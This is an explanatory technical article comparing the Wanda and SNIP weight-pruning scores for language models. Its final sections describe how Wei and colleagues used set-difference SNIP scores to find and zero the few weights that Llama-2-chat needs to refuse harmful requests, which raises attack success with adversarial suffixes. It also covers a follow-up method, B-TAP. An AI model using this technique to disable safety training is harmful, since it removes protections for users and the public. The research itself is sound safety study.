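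Sun and colleagues show that Wanda's score follows from SparseGPT's in two steps. In practice SparseGPT adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the matrix to keep the inversion stable. The first step sets $\lambda$ to zero. The second discards every entry of $XX^\top$ off the diagonal. The entries on the diagonal are the squared norms $\lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$, and the inverse of a diagonal matrix contains their reciprocals:

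$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{[(XX^\top)^{-1}]_{jj}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{W_{ij}^2}{1/\lVert X_j \rVert_2^2} = \left(|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2\right)^2$$

The discarded entries are the sums $\sum_t x_{j,t}x_{k,t}$ from the interaction term, so this step treats the inputs as unrelated to one another.

It also ignores compensation by other weights. If two inputs carry nearly the same signal, SparseGPT gives a weight on either of them a low score, because the weight on the other input can be adjusted to compensate. Wanda's score stays high because it assumes that the other weights will not change. This is a disadvantage for compression, but it better matches experiments in which a researcher disables some weights to see what breaks and leaves the rest unchanged.

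The same formula follows from Optimal Brain Damage, whose saliency is half the curvature times the squared weight. If the objective is the squared error in a layer's output, the curvature for $W_{ij}$ is $2\lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$, and the saliency is the square of the Wanda score. Sun and colleagues call Wanda a "renaissance" of the older method, applied to each neuron's output. Using this objective also removes the need to assume that training has reached a minimum, because an unpruned layer reproduces its own output exactly, so the error is at its minimum of zero and the slope is zero.

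### The pruning procedure

Sun and colleagues run the 128 calibration sequences through the model and prune the earliest layers first. For each linear layer, they compute the norms of the inputs, score every weight and set the lowest-scoring weights in each row to zero. At 50% sparsity, each row of a layer with 4,096 inputs loses 2,048 weights. They then pass the text through the pruned layer, so the norms for the next layer reflect the pruning so far. They don't need to recompute anything within a layer, because removing its weights does not change its inputs.

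Wanda doesn't change the weights it keeps. Sun and colleagues tested whether adjusting them, as SparseGPT does, would improve the pruned model. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, the adjustment made almost no difference, and perplexity stayed at about 7.3. At 70% sparsity, it lowered perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7, still well above the unpruned model's 5.7.

Wanda also needs very little calibration text. With a single calibration sequence, LLaMA-7B pruned to 50% had a perplexity of 7.46 with Wanda and 10.22 with SparseGPT. With 128 sequences, both had 7.26. Wanda estimates one norm per input, which is much easier than estimating the inverse of a matrix with millions of entries, as SparseGPT does.

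### Why rank within rows?

Most earlier methods ranked weights across a whole matrix or a whole network. Sun and colleagues compared different comparison groups on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity and obtained these perplexities:

| Comparison group | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 17.29 | 7.95 |
| Row (all weights into one output) | 13.41 | 7.26 |
| Column (all weights from one input) | 8.86 | 8.86 |

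Most of Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning comes from its score, and ranking weights within rows adds a smaller gain. If weights are ranked within columns instead, Wanda's score and magnitude give identical results, because all the weights in a column share one input norm. Magnitude pruning within columns does surprisingly well without any calibration text, probably because every input, including the outliers, keeps half of its weights.

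The benefit of ranking within rows is harder to explain. Row-wise ranking produced better models than matrix-wide ranking in the LLaMA test and on every OPT and BLOOM model that Sun and colleagues tried. On OPT-13B, for example, perplexity was 11.4 with row-wise ranking and 13.5 with matrix-wide ranking. But matrix-wide ranking can choose weights from anywhere in the matrix, so the squared scores of the weights it removes never add up to more than they would with row-wise ranking. By Wanda's own measure, it should do at least as well.

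A layer's total error must therefore be a poor guide for comparing its outputs. A row of small weights produces a small output, so a cut-off shared across rows removes most of that row, even if later layers depend on it. Ranking weights within each row prevents this. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about attention heads, which keep working with fewer weights because every row retains its most important ones. Losing entire rows can do severe damage. When Yang, Zhen and colleagues (2025) removed the rows with the lowest average Wanda scores in *Wanda++*, perplexity was 9.1 with 10% of the rows gone, 119 with 30% and about 8,800 with 50%.

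In contrast to the results for language models, Sun and colleagues found matrix-wide ranking slightly better than ranking within rows when they pruned two image classifiers, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the transformer DeiT-B. DeiT-B has the same basic architecture as a language model, so architecture alone cannot explain the difference. Perhaps the outputs within an image classifier's layers are more similar in scale, so a shared cut-off rarely removes most of a row. Sun and colleagues did not test this, and suggest only that the benefit of ranking within rows may be specific to language models.

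More recent results show that row-wise ranking is not always better in language models either. Ilin and Richtárik pruned only the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others. At 80% sparsity, switching from row-wise to matrix-wide ranking lowered perplexity from 4.55 to 4.13 on Llama-2-70B and from 4.55 to 4.31 on Qwen2.5-72B, but raised it from 4.98 to 17.69 on Llama-3.1-70B. Row-wise ranking is the safer choice because it was only slightly worse on the first two models and much better on the third.

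### Accuracy and speed in the original tests

Sun and colleagues measured mean accuracy on seven tasks without giving the models any worked examples. The results for the smallest and largest LLaMA models, in percent, were:

| Model and pattern | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 50% unstructured | 59.99 | 46.94 | 54.94 | 54.21 |
| LLaMA-7B, 2:4 | 59.99 | 44.73 | 50.60 | 48.53 |
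| LLaMA-65B, 50% unstructured | 66.97 | 62.74 | 66.30 | 66.67 |
| LLaMA-65B, 2:4 | 66.97 | 61.28 | 62.57 | 62.84 |

Wanda nearly matched SparseGPT on the small model and slightly exceeded it on the large one. The result at 65B was near-perfect, but perplexity still rose from 3.56 to 4.57. Losses were also larger on harder tests. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, LLaMA-2-13B's score fell from 61.7% to 55.0% at 50% sparsity.

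Whether a pruned large model is more accurate than a smaller unpruned one depends on the sparsity pattern. LLaMA-65B was more accurate than the unpruned LLaMA-30B, which scored 65.38%, when half its weights were removed in no fixed pattern, but less accurate when it was pruned under the 2:4 rule.

Wanda's clearest advantage was speed. Computing the scores for LLaMA-7B took 0.54 seconds with Wanda and 203 seconds with SparseGPT. For LLaMA-65B, it took 5.6 seconds with Wanda and 1,353 seconds with SparseGPT. These times exclude the forward pass, which both methods need. When Yang and colleagues timed the whole process for a 7B model on newer hardware, Wanda took 55 seconds and SparseGPT took 322.

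The pruned models themselves gained less speed. With 2:4 sparsity, the linear layers of LLaMA-65B ran about 1.6 times as fast, but LLaMA-7B as a whole ran only 1.24 times as fast. In *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026) considered Wanda for compressing a Polish language model from 11 billion weights to 7.35 billion. Because removing single weights often brings little real speedup, they instead removed whole components and retrained the smaller model to imitate the original. Their model kept about 90% of the original's performance and ran up to 50% faster.

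### Higher sparsity and newer models

Wanda's performance worsens quickly above 50% sparsity. On LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues found a perplexity of 7.3 at 50%, 10.7 at 60%, 84.5 at 70% and about 5,000 at 80%. SparseGPT was only slightly better at 60%, with 10.5, but far better at 80%, with about 200. Larger models can be pruned more, but only up to a point. LLaMA-2-70B had a perplexity of 3.1 before pruning, 5.0 at 60% sparsity and about 100 at 80%. With 80% of its weights removed, it still had about 14 billion but was far worse than an unpruned model with 7 billion.

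Pruning to the same sparsity can damage one model much more than another of similar size. In *STADE*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of several models. Perplexity rose by 27% on Llama-2-7B (from 5.47 to 6.92), 55% on Llama-3.1-8B (from 6.24 to 9.65) and only 17% on Qwen3-8B. The 2:4 pattern widened the gap, raising perplexity to 22.9 on Llama-3.1-8B and 16.4 on Qwen3-8B.

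### How much the calibration text matters

When Sun and colleagues drew five different random samples from C4, the perplexity of LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity varied by only about 0.01. This shows that Wanda is robust to the choice of sequences within one source, but the experiment did not compare sources. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023), the first broad study of how the source matters, found that it could substantially change a compressed model's performance. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) compared several sources on nine tasks. C4 reliably gave usable models, but it was not the best choice, even among collections of ordinary training text.

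The effect of calibration text depends on the ability being tested. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that it made little difference to tasks such as recognising paraphrases, but a large difference to judging the sentiment of reviews and answering easy science questions. Across 15 sources, Xu and colleagues found that text that was harder for the model to predict tended to preserve general language ability better, but mathematics and coding worse.

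Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, are a particularly difficult case. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) tested them with SparseGPT at 60% sparsity and under the 2:4 rule. Calibrating on ordinary training text caused performance to drop sharply, and calibrating on selected samples of the model's own reasoning worked better. The models calibrated on C4 also wrote longer answers, which offsets part of the computation that pruning saves.

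In Wanda, the calibration text affects the scores only through the input norms. A layer with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 norms, which all its rows share. A different text therefore raises or lowers all the scores in a column by the same factor. It changes the ranking within a row only if it changes some inputs' norms relative to others.

### STADE, Wanda++ and QK-Wanda

Several groups have tried to improve the score without giving up its simplicity. STADE starts from the observation that an input may have an average value far from zero. Removing its weight then shifts the layer's output by a constant amount, on average, and adding that constant back repairs this part of the damage. Only the input's variation around its average is lost for good. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues therefore subtract the average before taking the norm:

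$$S_{ij}^{\text{STADE}} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j - \bar{x}_j \rVert_2$$

The two scores agree when each input feature averages zero across tokens. According to the paper comparing them, Wanda is optimal only in that case, which should occur in models that use LayerNorm, a step that subtracts an average before each layer. But LayerNorm averages over the features of one token, which does not guarantee that each feature averages zero across many tokens. Llama and Qwen models use a variant that does not subtract an average.

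Wanda++, from Yang and colleagues, brings back some gradient information at limited cost. It treats each block of the model separately and measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the block's output. With $G_{ij}$ for that gradient and $\alpha$ set to 100, the score is

$$S_{ij}^{\text{Wanda++}} = \left(\alpha\,G_{ij} + \lVert X_j \rVert_2\right) \cdot |W_{ij}|$$

The method then slightly adjusts the surviving weights so that the pruned block's output stays close to the original. It repeats the scoring and adjustment several times. Pruning a 7B model took 290 seconds.

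The two papers report these perplexities, with slightly different set-ups:

| Model and pattern | Wanda → STADE | Wanda → Wanda++ |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 50% unstructured | 7.26 → 7.43 | 7.26 → 7.02 |
| LLaMA-7B, 2:4 | 11.52 → 11.38 | 11.53 → 9.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 50% unstructured | 9.65 → 9.47 | 9.99 → 9.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2:4 | 22.87 → 20.52 | 24.83 → 18.32 |

STADE's gains are small and not entirely reliable. On Qwen3-4B with the 2:4 pattern, it raised perplexity from 30 to 133. Its theory also does not explain its gains. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues reran the method without adding the constants back and got almost identical results, even though without those constants Wanda's score, not STADE's, is the exact output change.

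Most of the improvement in Wanda++ comes from adjusting the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B with the 2:4 pattern, the new score alone lowered perplexity only from 24.8 to 24.5. Wanda's original score with the adjustments lowered it to 19.4, and the full method lowered it to 18.3. Wanda++ still performs poorly on very sparse models. At 80% sparsity, its perplexity was about 1,590, compared with 1,940 for Wanda.

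QK-Wanda modifies the Wanda score to better preserve the product of queries and keys in attention. The model multiplies the query of one token by the key of another, so an error in a query changes the product more where the matching part of the keys is large. Ilin and Richtárik therefore multiply the squared Wanda score of each query weight by the squared norm of the corresponding key values, and that of each key weight by the squared norm of the corresponding query values. With 80% of the query and key weights removed from Llama-2-70B, perplexity was 3.63, compared with 4.55 for Wanda and 3.32 for the unpruned model.

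On Llama-3.1-70B, the same change lowered the error in the intermediate query–key products from 5.3% to 3.3%, but it made the model much worse at predicting text, raising perplexity from 4.98 to 18.89. Mean accuracy on seven tasks fell only slightly, from 66.6% to 65.9%.

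## When do the two scores disagree?

Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of its input, while SNIP multiplies the weight's size by a gradient that contains the same input. The scores disagree when an input is strong but does not rise and fall across tokens in step with the loss's sensitivity to the output. This follows from the two formulas, so it holds for any linear layer, but measuring how large the disagreement is in a real model requires experiments.

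### One notation for both scores

Let $x_j(t)$ be input $j$ at token $t$, and let $d_i(t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to output $i$ at that token. Leaving out SNIP's division by the total, which doesn't affect the ranking, the scores are

$$S^{\text{Wanda}}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j \rVert_2, \qquad S^{\text{SNIP}}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\Big|\sum_t d_i(t)\,x_j(t)\Big|$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products of two lists can't be larger in size than the product of their norms. Therefore

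$$S^{\text{SNIP}}_{ij} \;\le\; \lVert d_i \rVert_2 \; S^{\text{Wanda}}_{ij}$$

The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ is the same for every weight in row $i$, so when Wanda ranks the weights in a row, it ranks them by an upper bound on their SNIP scores. The gap between the score and the bound also has a simple form:

$$S^{\text{SNIP}}_{ij} = \lVert d_i \rVert_2 \; |\cos\theta_{ij}| \; S^{\text{Wanda}}_{ij}$$

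Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors with one entry per token. Its cosine has absolute value 1 when the lists are proportional and is 0 when the products of their entries sum to zero. Within a row, only this cosine can make the two scores rank weights differently.

The bound means that a weight with a very low Wanda score must also have a low SNIP score, but a weight with a high Wanda score can have any SNIP score from zero up to the bound. The two methods should therefore agree more about which weights are unimportant than about which matter most. This is more reassuring for compression, which removes the lowest-ranked weights, than for a researcher who wants the top 1%.

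The bound also requires both scores to cover the same tokens, which they do not in the experiments of Wei and colleagues. They leave the prompt's activations out of Wanda's norm to measure what contributes to the reply. SNIP's loss also covers only the reply, but the reply depends on the prompt through attention, so the gradients at prompt tokens are generally nonzero and enter the sum. A weight whose input is active only while the model processes a harmful request can therefore have a Wanda score of zero and a high SNIP score.

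Masking the whole prompt also leaves out the position where the model predicts the first word of its reply, because a language model predicts each token from the position before it. This may matter for refusals, because an opening such as "Sure" or "I am sorry" strongly affects the rest of the reply.

### A worked example

In a small example, one output has three inputs and the calibration text has two tokens. The gradient at the output is 0.4 at the first token and −0.3 at the second, so its norm over the two tokens is 0.5.

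| Weight | Input at the two tokens | Input norm | Wanda score | Upper bound on SNIP | Size of cosine | SNIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 8 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4, 3 | 5 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 2.0 | 0.6, −0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For the weight of 0.5, the sum in SNIP's score is $0.4 \times 6 - 0.3 \times 8 = 0$. Its input is the strongest of the three, but raising the output lowers the loss at one token as much as it increases the loss at the other. For the weight of 0.8, the sum is $1.6 - 0.9 = 0.7$, which gives a score of 0.56. For the weight of 2.0, it is $0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48$, which gives 0.96. The input to this last weight is weak, but it changes sign together with the gradient, so the two terms add. SNIP therefore ranks the three weights in the reverse of Wanda's order.

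If we now treat each token as a separate example and average the absolute values, as Wei and colleagues do across replies, the weight of 0.5 scores $0.5 \times (2.4 + 2.4)/2 = 1.2$. The others score $0.8 \times (1.6 + 0.9)/2 = 1.0$ and $2.0 \times (0.24 + 0.24)/2 = 0.48$. The order now matches Wanda's, although the weights, inputs and gradients have not changed.

The choice matters just as much in a real model. In *Beyond Size*, Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023) removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, using gradients from 128 sequences of C4. When they summed the gradients across sequences before taking the absolute value, the pruned model had a perplexity of 119.7, far worse than the 16.0 from magnitude pruning. Summing the absolute values instead gave 7.17, the L2 norm of the gradients gave 7.09, and Wanda gave 6.92. Summing the absolute values produces the same ranking as Wei and colleagues'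 version of SNIP, so on ordinary text that version is nearly as good as Wanda for compression.

The failure of the summed gradients fits the formula with the cosine. The calibration set held about 262,000 tokens. Two unrelated lists of that length, with values scattered around zero, typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in magnitude, but a particular pair could have 0.001 or 0.004 by chance. These chance differences can outweigh real differences in weights and inputs. Das and colleagues also compared the patterns of removed weights in one attention matrix and found the summed version noisier.

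Algebra also suggests why the per-example version is so close to Wanda. Suppose each token is its own example and the size of the gradient at output $i$ is unrelated to the size of input $j$. The average of $d_i(t)^2 x_j(t)^2$ is then the average of $d_i(t)^2$ times the average of $x_j(t)^2$, and the L2 version ranks the weights in a row exactly as Wanda does. If each token is its own example, gradients therefore add information only where an input tends to be active at the tokens that matter most to the loss. Real examples are whole sequences, so gradients from different tokens still partly cancel within each example.

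### Slope and curvature

A SNIP score of zero doesn't mean that a weight is unimportant. Das and colleagues derive a formula that contains both scores and helps to show why. They extend Optimal Brain Surgeon by keeping the first-order term. They then treat the inputs as unrelated and assume that the loss is equally curved in every output of the layer, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Removing one weight then changes the loss by

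$$\Delta L \approx \left(|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j \rVert_2\right)^2 - W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

The first term is the square of the Wanda score and the second is the signed SNIP score. If the curvature is some other constant $c$, the first term becomes $\frac{1}{2}c$ times the squared Wanda score.

In the worked example with $c = 0.01$, removing the weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 2.0 one at a time changes the loss by about 0.13, −0.48 and −0.94, and SNIP ranks the weights correctly by the size of these changes. With $c = 0.1$, the changes are 1.25, 0.24 and −0.76, so the weight of 0.5, which SNIP scored at zero, has the largest effect. The first-order term grows in proportion to the change in output, while the curvature term, which Wanda uses, grows with its square and so matters more for large changes.

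A negative number means that removing the weight makes the calibration reply more likely. Neither score in the table shows this direction, because reversing the sign of the gradient at both tokens would reverse the first-order effects but leave every score unchanged. SNIP has a signed version that keeps the direction, but Wanda doesn't, since the sign of a weight alone doesn't show whether a larger output makes the reply more likely.

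Das and colleagues also tried a version of their formula as a pruning score, with an absolute value in place of the signed product. Subtracting this term gave a perplexity above 9,000, and adding it gave about 6.9. The failure of subtraction doesn't refute the formula, because subtracting an absolute value lowers the score of every weight with a large gradient, including those whose removal would raise the loss. For practical use, they dropped the square and settled on the combined score that Wanda++ later adopted. Their version uses gradients of the whole model's loss instead of a single block's, and sums their absolute values over the calibration sequences.

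### What Wanda can learn from the calibration text

Wanda's scores depend on the calibration text only through the input norms, which are far fewer than the weights. The query, key and value matrices in a Llama block read the same input, so they share one set of norms. The gate and up matrices in the feed-forward layer share another. In total, Llama-2-7B has about 750,000 norms for 6.5 billion weights. SNIP instead computes a separate sum from the calibration text for each weight.

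Suppose an input to a layer is larger whenever the model refuses. Wanda then raises the score of every weight that multiplies that input, including weights that feed outputs that don't affect the refusal. SNIP raises a weight's score only if the loss also depends on the output that weight feeds.

Wanda's score also can't include a chosen objective. Suppose a researcher wants to know which weights favour a refusal over a harmful answer to the same request. SNIP lets them define the loss as the difference between the two replies' log-probabilities, whereas Wanda only lets them run both replies through the model and compare the activations. The resulting Wanda scores show which inputs are large while the model processes a refusal, and those inputs may reflect the refusal's style, length or vocabulary as much as the decision to refuse.

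### Removing several weights together

Neither score accounts for interactions between removed weights. In the worked example, removing the weights 0.5 and 0.8 together causes a squared change in output of 79.4, but their squared Wanda scores add up to 41.

SNIP's first-order estimate for removing several weights is the sum of their individual signed estimates, but the absolute values don't add up this way. If removing one weight raises the loss by 1 and removing another lowers it by 1, both rank high, although removing both should leave the loss almost unchanged.

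When a method removes whole groups of weights, a group's score can depend on whether the absolute value is taken before or after summing. In *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026), the gradient-based score is the absolute value of the sum of signed products, so opposing effects can cancel. The Wanda-style score avoids this cancellation because its terms are never negative. For the three weights in the example, the gradient-based score would be 1.52 and the Wanda-style score 11.

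### The link to attribution patching

SNIP makes the same approximation for weights that attribution patching makes for activations. To find which activations a behaviour depends on, researchers can replace one activation with its value from another input and measure how the model's output changes. This test, called activation patching, is exact but needs a separate forward pass for each activation. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying the difference in each activation between the two inputs by its gradient.

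If the replacement value is zero, the two methods are directly connected. Adding the signed SNIP scores along a row gives

$$\sum_j W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t y_i(t)\,d_i(t)$$

provided that the layer adds no constant to its outputs. Apart from its sign, the right-hand side is attribution patching's estimate of what happens if output $i$ becomes zero at every token. In the example both sides equal 1.52. SNIP thus divides the estimate for a neuron among its incoming weights. Both methods ignore curvature.

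Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression*, tested a similar estimate by removing experts from mixture-of-experts models. Experts are small networks within a layer, and each token passes through only a few of them. For Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, the product of an expert's output and its gradient had a correlation of 0.959 with the true effect of removing the expert. Including curvature raised the correlation to 1.000 but took about 17 times as long. This is good evidence that straight-line estimates can work even for large components. But the loss in this test measured how far a layer's output moved from its original value. The loss on a refusal also depends on all the later layers, so the estimate could be less accurate for refusals.

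### Rows, matrices and layers

The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ reflects how strongly the loss depends on output $i$. It is the same for every weight in a row, so it doesn't affect their ranking within the row, but it differs between rows. Wanda leaves this factor out, which may partly explain why Wanda usually works better with row-wise ranking.

SNIP scores include the size of the loss gradient at each row's output, so in principle they can be compared across rows. Wei and colleagues rank both scores within rows, which discards SNIP's information about which outputs matter. SNIP then differs from Wanda only in the cosine between the input activations and the output gradients, and in how that cosine combines across examples.

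Matrix-wide ranking might therefore work better for SNIP, although row-wise ranking did better in the closest test. The combined score of Das and colleagues gave a perplexity of 6.86 when they ranked weights within rows, 7.45 within whole matrices and 10.16 within columns. That score includes Wanda's term, so the result doesn't show which ranking is best for SNIP alone.

Ding and colleagues found that average weights and activations grew with depth while gradients shrank. Ranking the whole network by Wanda score would therefore tend to favour later layers. SNIP multiplies weights by gradients, so these opposing trends partly offset each other, but it still has the bias against large layers that causes layer collapse.

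### How much more do gradients cost?

SNIP needs an extra backward pass and has to store a number for every weight, while Wanda stores one per input. Das and colleagues report that computing the gradients for LLaMA-7B took 71 seconds and 62 GB of memory on an A100 processor. The 13B model took 102 seconds and 96 GB. Researchers can reuse the gradients at any sparsity. With the gradients already computed, scoring and removing the 7B model's weights takes 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.26 for Wanda.

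Yang and colleagues measured a much longer running time when they ran the same method from its published code, even though they used a newer processor. Computing gradients and pruning a 7B model took 5,801 seconds, about a hundred times as long as Wanda. That run needed only 26 GB of memory, so the set-up may have saved memory by running more slowly. For a 65B model, the gradient-based method took nearly 14 hours and Wanda took about 10 minutes.

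Both scores take much less compute than removing parts of the model and measuring the effect. Ding and colleagues needed 130 GPU hours to remove the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B one at a time and measure each effect, but only 5.2 hours to estimate the effects from gradients. The difference in compute between SNIP and Wanda rarely matters for safety research. Wei and colleagues report that a typical pruning experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat takes 0.2 GPU hours.

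### Which score works better for compression?

Adding gradients to Wanda usually helps a little. On LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity, the combined score of Das and colleagues lowered perplexity from 6.92 to 6.86. Across five random calibration sets, their result ranged from 6.86 to 6.89, always below Wanda's 6.92. Mean accuracy on six tasks rose from 61.2% to 63.1% for LLaMA-7B, but only from 72.9% to 73.2% for Qwen3-14B.

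Yang and colleagues found larger gains from the combined score on some small models. At 50% sparsity, perplexity was 12.4 with Wanda and 10.8 with the combined score for OpenLLaMA-3B, and 9.99 and 9.90 for Llama-3.1-8B. At higher sparsity, neither score was consistently better. Wanda had lower perplexity at 60% (9.7 against 10.4), the combined score at 70% (54.6 against 76.2), and Wanda again at 80%, where both pruned models were useless.

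Ding and colleagues made the widest comparison. They changed only the score in their method for removing channels, which are the columns of weights attached to one input inside an expert. They removed half the channels of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, then briefly fine-tuned the model. The table gives percentage scores on science questions (ARC-c), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

| Channel score | ARC-c | GSM8K | HumanEval |
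|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 40.4 | 61.5 | 34.2 |
| Weight | 38.0 | 25.9 | 18.9 |
| Activation | 40.0 | 58.2 | 30.5 |
| Gradient of activation | 39.0 | 51.7 | 26.8 |
| Weight × activation (Wanda) | 38.2 | 33.7 | 28.7 |
| Activation × its gradient | 38.7 | 46.3 | 26.2 |
| Weight × its gradient (SNIP) | 39.2 | 41.5 | 24.4 |

SNIP clearly beat Wanda in mathematics but lost in programming by seven of the test's 164 problems. Activation alone beat both on every test, and multiplying it by the weights lowered performance in mathematics by 24.5 points. This result doesn't apply to single weights, because a score based on activation alone would remove the same inputs from every row of a matrix. The scores performed almost equally well on the science questions, so testing only commonsense and general knowledge would have missed most of the difference.

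## How did pruning scores become a way to find safety-critical weights?

To compress a model, engineers compute a pruning score for each weight on general text and discard the weights with the lowest scores. In February 2024, Wei and colleagues at Princeton University instead computed the same scores on refusals of harmful requests and looked for the weights with the highest scores, because refusals should depend most on those. They then set the selected weights to zero and tested whether the model still refused.

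This reversal requires more accurate scores. A compression method can misrank many weights without much harm, but a researcher who removes only a few percent of the weights needs the top of the ranking to be correct.

Wei and colleagues wanted to explain why safety training is so fragile. Cleverly worded prompts can get around it, and fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken it by accident. If refusals depend on a few weights that do little else, an attack would only have to disturb those weights. Earlier studies had looked for this kind of structure in larger units, such as attention heads or whole blocks. Wei's group looked at single weights, which they confusingly call "neurons".

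They studied the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat because Meta had published the weights and trained the models extensively for safety. Meta also offers the same models without any safety training, so the group argued that its experiments gave attackers little they didn't already have.

### The safety set and the utility set

The requests came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions. Wei and colleagues kept 100 for testing, gave the other 420 to Llama-2-7B-chat, and saved its refusals. This produced 7,220 request-refusal pairs, or about 17 per instruction. They describe no separate set for the 13B model, so its scores were apparently computed from the 7B model's refusals.

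The safety set has two versions, one with the whole reply and one with only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". Both gave very similar results, probably because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once the model has begun it, so the later words add little to the loss or its gradient.

The utility set represents everything else the model should be able to do. It consists of 45,874 instruction-answer pairs from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public training set, after a phrase filter removed anything related to safety. For each score, the group drew 128 pairs from the relevant set, the same number of examples that Sun and colleagues used for compression.

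### Why the highest scores were not enough

Refusing a request takes general ability as well as safety training. To refuse a request for steps to commit fraud, a model has to interpret the request, identify fraud as illegal and write a reply. A weight needed for grammar will therefore score highly on refusals, even though it is not specific to safety.

The first experiment confirmed this. When Wei and colleagues used either SNIP or Wanda to remove the weights that scored highest on the safety set, the 7B model stopped refusing, but its mean accuracy on six benchmark tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. That is no better than random guessing, which would score about 0.375 because three of the tasks offer two possible answers and the other three normally offer four. A model this damaged can't write much of anything, including a proper refusal, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about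 safety.

The solution was to score every weight twice, once on each set, and to spare the weights that matter for ordinary tasks. Let $I^s_{ij}$ be a weight's score on the safety set and $I^u_{ij}$ its score on the utility set. Within each row $i$ of a matrix, the group defined

$$S^s(q) = \{(i,j) : I^s_{ij} \text{ is in the top } q\% \text{ of row } i\}$$

$$S^u(p) = \{(i,j) : I^u_{ij} \text{ is in the top } p\% \text{ of row } i\}$$

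and selected the set difference

$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) - S^u(p)$$

Suppose a row has ten weights, of which weights 1, 2 and 3 rank highest for safety and weights 2, 3, 4 and 5 rank highest for utility. The set difference contains only weight 1.

The number of selected weights depends on how much the two rankings agree. If they were unrelated, the selected share of each row would be about $q(1-p)$, with $p$ and $q$ as fractions. If they were identical and $p$ was at least as large as $q$, no weights would be selected. Safety and utility rankings overlap, so the actual share is between these two extremes.

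The cut-offs are sharp, so a weight counts as irrelevant to utility even if it scores only slightly below the protected top group for utility. Wei and colleagues used only SNIP for the subtraction, because it had done slightly better than Wanda in early trials, so their main result is about SNIP.

### What the models did without the selected weights

The group measured the attack success rate (ASR) in three situations. The first was ordinary use, with the system prompt that normally instructs the model to behave safely. In the second, they left out the system prompt and added a text suffix that an algorithm had optimised to provoke an answer. In the third, they also left out the system prompt, sampled five replies to each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one reply did not refuse.

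Before pruning, the 7B model had an ASR of zero in ordinary use. The table shows the range of the best results Wei and colleagues list for it after pruning.

| Share of weights removed | ASR, ordinary use | ASR, added suffix | ASR, repeated sampling | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 0.06–0.21 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.54–0.58 |
| 1% to 3% | 0.70–0.92 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.51–0.53 |

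Removing less than 3% of the weights took away most refusals and left accuracy above 0.5, compared with 0.35 after removing the highest-scoring weights without the subtraction. The subtraction separates weights needed for refusals from weights needed for these six tasks. The pattern was similar for the 13B model, where the effect of attacks is easier to interpret because none of the suffixes worked on the intact model, while some already worked on the intact 7B model. Removing less than 1% of the 13B model's weights raised its attack success rate with a suffix to between 0.82 and 0.92.

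The loss of general ability is larger than it first appears. Guessing would score 0.375, so a model with an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.53 keeps between two thirds and three quarters of the intact 7B model's ability above that level. The models that scored closest to the intact model's 0.58 all still refused most harmful requests in ordinary use. The abstract of the conference version by Wei and colleagues says the removal happens "without significantly impacting utility". The October 2024 revision changes this to "only mildly impacting utility", which is more accurate but still slightly understates the loss.

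The six tasks also only require the model to choose between given answers, so they don't test whether it can still write a coherent paragraph, solve a mathematics problem or produce working code. They could therefore have missed a loss of coding ability like the one Xu and colleagues found.

Wei and colleagues tried many combinations of $p$ and $q$ and report the best. They mention no separate data for choosing it, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They also did not compare the selected weights with an equal number of randomly chosen ones in this experiment. They used random removal only in another experiment, on pruning the weights with the lowest safety scores.

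### Is the safety-critical region 3% of the model?

The paper's best-known figure is that safety-critical weights make up about 3% of the model. Wei and colleagues set 3% as an upper limit when they compared methods, so it isn't a measurement of how many weights are safety-critical. Their experiments show that removing some set of weights below this limit is enough to disrupt refusals, but not that this set is the smallest or the only one that would do so.

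Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the original study, introduced Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP) in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. Like the original method, B-TAP excludes utility weights, but it selects weights by signed SNIP score. The group mainly wanted to find the weights that produce harmful answers, but they also needed models that no longer refused. For a similar change in behaviour, the original method removed about 2,600 times as many weights as B-TAP and did somewhat more damage to general ability.

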